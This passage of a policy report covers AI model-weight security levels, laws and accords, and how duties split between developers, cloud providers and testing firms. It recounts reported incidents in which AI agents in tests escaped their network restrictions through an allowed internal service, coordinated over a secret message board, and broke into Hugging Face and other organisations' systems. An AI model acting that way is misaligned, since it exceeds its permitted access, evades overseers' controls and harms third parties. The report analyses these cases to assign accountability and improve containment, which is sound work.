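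RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3's safeguards would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

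The levels are still useful for finding gaps. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the attackers at SL4 and SL5, so a developer that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer might guard its main copy of the weights well and still have them stolen from a forgotten backup.

### The fifth level, and where developers are now

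Work on SL5 has continued since RAND's report. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, are helping to write a plan and a standard for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They argue that AI data centres need their own standard, one that its authors can update and that slows developers down as little as possible.

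The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the White House to coordinate the work across government over two to three years, which is consistent with RAND's view that companies can't reach SL5 by themselves. The institute's proposal covers hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to that knowledge, listing 44 attacks and defining another set of five levels. An employee can give away a training method in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent.

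Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that developers' levels weren't public and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. If so, those developers lacked one of the controls for SL2. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to states.

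Even that estimate of "roughly SL3" may be generous, and it is one commentator's opinion, without an outside assessment to support it. The same essay describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when a group of unauthorised users reached its Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model isn't the same as stealing its weights, but under RAND's SL3, a developer's suppliers should be as secure as the developer.

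### Which security commitments are binding?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out one way to meet this requirement.

A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security commits to stating which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The developer must then choose safeguards to match. The code's objectives include protecting unreleased weights in storage and in use, guarding against insiders, and testing whether the safeguards work. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

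Illinois is the third US state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to add a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

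The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a safety framework and comply with it from January 2028. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff. The developer's auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

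These rules address the worry that auditors have little reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. But the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer that wrote its framework to stop only criminals could pass its audit every year, even if a foreign intelligence agency could easily steal the weights.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a thief could copy an entire model without meeting this part of the definition. The other parts cover catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A test in which a model broke into another company's computers might not meet any of them.

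The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should, among other things, keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

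| Arrangement | Is it binding? | What it adds on security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act | A stated set of attackers, and safeguards to match | The European Commission |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | A published framework that covers unreleased weights | An independent auditor, every year |
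| White House accord | No | Controls on what models do, including hacking | An outside auditor or evaluator |

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore each report a successful audit after very different examinations. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

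### When a developer rents its computing power

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers, but a developer that rents computers can't carry out all of them. It can decide which employees may use the weights, but it can't post guards at someone else's data centre or search the building for hidden devices. As in the retailer's case, each duty should be split until one company controls each part, and that company should be accountable for it.

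| Duty | Accountable company | What it needs from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and inspecting the building | Compute provider | The developer's list of approved visitors |
| Supplying genuine, unmodified hardware | Compute provider | The developer's security requirements |
| Choosing who can use the weights, and controlling the encryption keys | Developer | A key service that the provider's staff can't read |
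| Choosing the limit on outgoing data | Developer | Hardware that can enforce it |
| Making sure that hardware enforces the limit | Compute provider | The developer's chosen limit |
| Reporting a suspected intrusion at the data centre | Compute provider | A contact at the developer who can act at any hour |

The provider's employees are especially hard to guard against because they are insiders whom the developer didn't hire and can't supervise. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, would reduce the need to trust them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use. If the chips support confidential computing, the provider can offer it, but the developer has to turn it on and confirm that it works.

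A developer can inherit some of its cloud provider's controls, as federal agencies do under FedRAMP. RAND's SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's standards for high-impact systems, so a provider authorised at that level already meets part of SL4. But if several developers rent from the same provider, one failure could expose all their models, much as Microsoft's lost signing key exposed many customers.

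The higher levels also require changes that customers can't make through settings. RAND says SL5 means rethinking how companies build data centres, and the provider would have to do that before the developer started using them. The developer can pay for the work and require it by contract, but it keeps its legal duty under the AI Act because that duty covers the infrastructure.

In the retailer's chain, the copy of the model stored on the cloud platform also needs protection. A developer that offers its model through three platforms has to trust all three, because a thief can target whichever copy is least protected.

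### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got around their internet restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI set the test's limits and ran the test, so those duties are easy to assign, but it is harder to say who should have detected the break-in and given notice of it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. OpenAI had blocked the agents' internet access but let them use an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection. It had also given them tasks that might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with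 one another came from that group. OpenAI now thinks that the agents needed an acceptable way to give up.

Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, noticed the intrusion first and publicly disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was running the test, but its security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but this evidence didn't get to the people who could have stopped the tests. The managers who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed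 to act on them.

OpenAI says it connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from a presentation OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

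Hugging Face's investigation supports OpenAI's explanation of the motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't shift responsibility to Hugging Face. The agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, as well as credentials that its users had left exposed. Hugging Face is responsible for repairing its software, the users for their credentials, and OpenAI for letting its agents attack either.

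Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. OpenAI (2026) brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis focusing on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and the alert on 19 July fall outside those dates, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it handled its duties of detection and notice.

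### When another company runs the test

Other developers have reported cases similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic has reported four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its environment.

OpenAI had the model, the test environment and the records in one company, but developers also hire specialists such as Irregular to test their models. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. If a testing company builds the closed environment and calls the model over the developer's API, each company has only some of the controls needed to stop an escape.

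| Duty | Accountable company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing off the test environment | Testing company | It builds the environment and sets its connections |
| Deciding which of the model's safeguards to turn off | Developer | Only the developer can change them |
| Watching for connections to outside systems | Testing company | It has the network logs |
| Cutting off the model | Developer | It can refuse further requests at once |
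| Telling the organisations affected | Testing company | Its logs show whose systems the model reached |

The last assignment, which makes the testing company accountable for warning the victim, is debatable. The developer has more staff and is better known, so the victim might take its warning more seriously. But the developer sees only the model's requests and replies, and might need days to work out which company was attacked. Making the testing company accountable saves that time, provided the contract also requires it to tell the developer immediately and forbids the developer from delaying the warning to protect its reputation. If the contract doesn't mention the warning, each company may assume that the other has sent it.

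The developer should also ask for proof that the environment is closed before it turns off any safeguards. Part of that proof can be a pass-or-fail check like those for cloud accounts. A program inside the environment tries to reach an outside website, and the test can't start if the program succeeds. OpenAI's environment would probably have passed this check, because the agents got out through a service that was supposed to be connected. The check would therefore have to try every service the agents can use, and the testing company would have to run it again whenever it added one.
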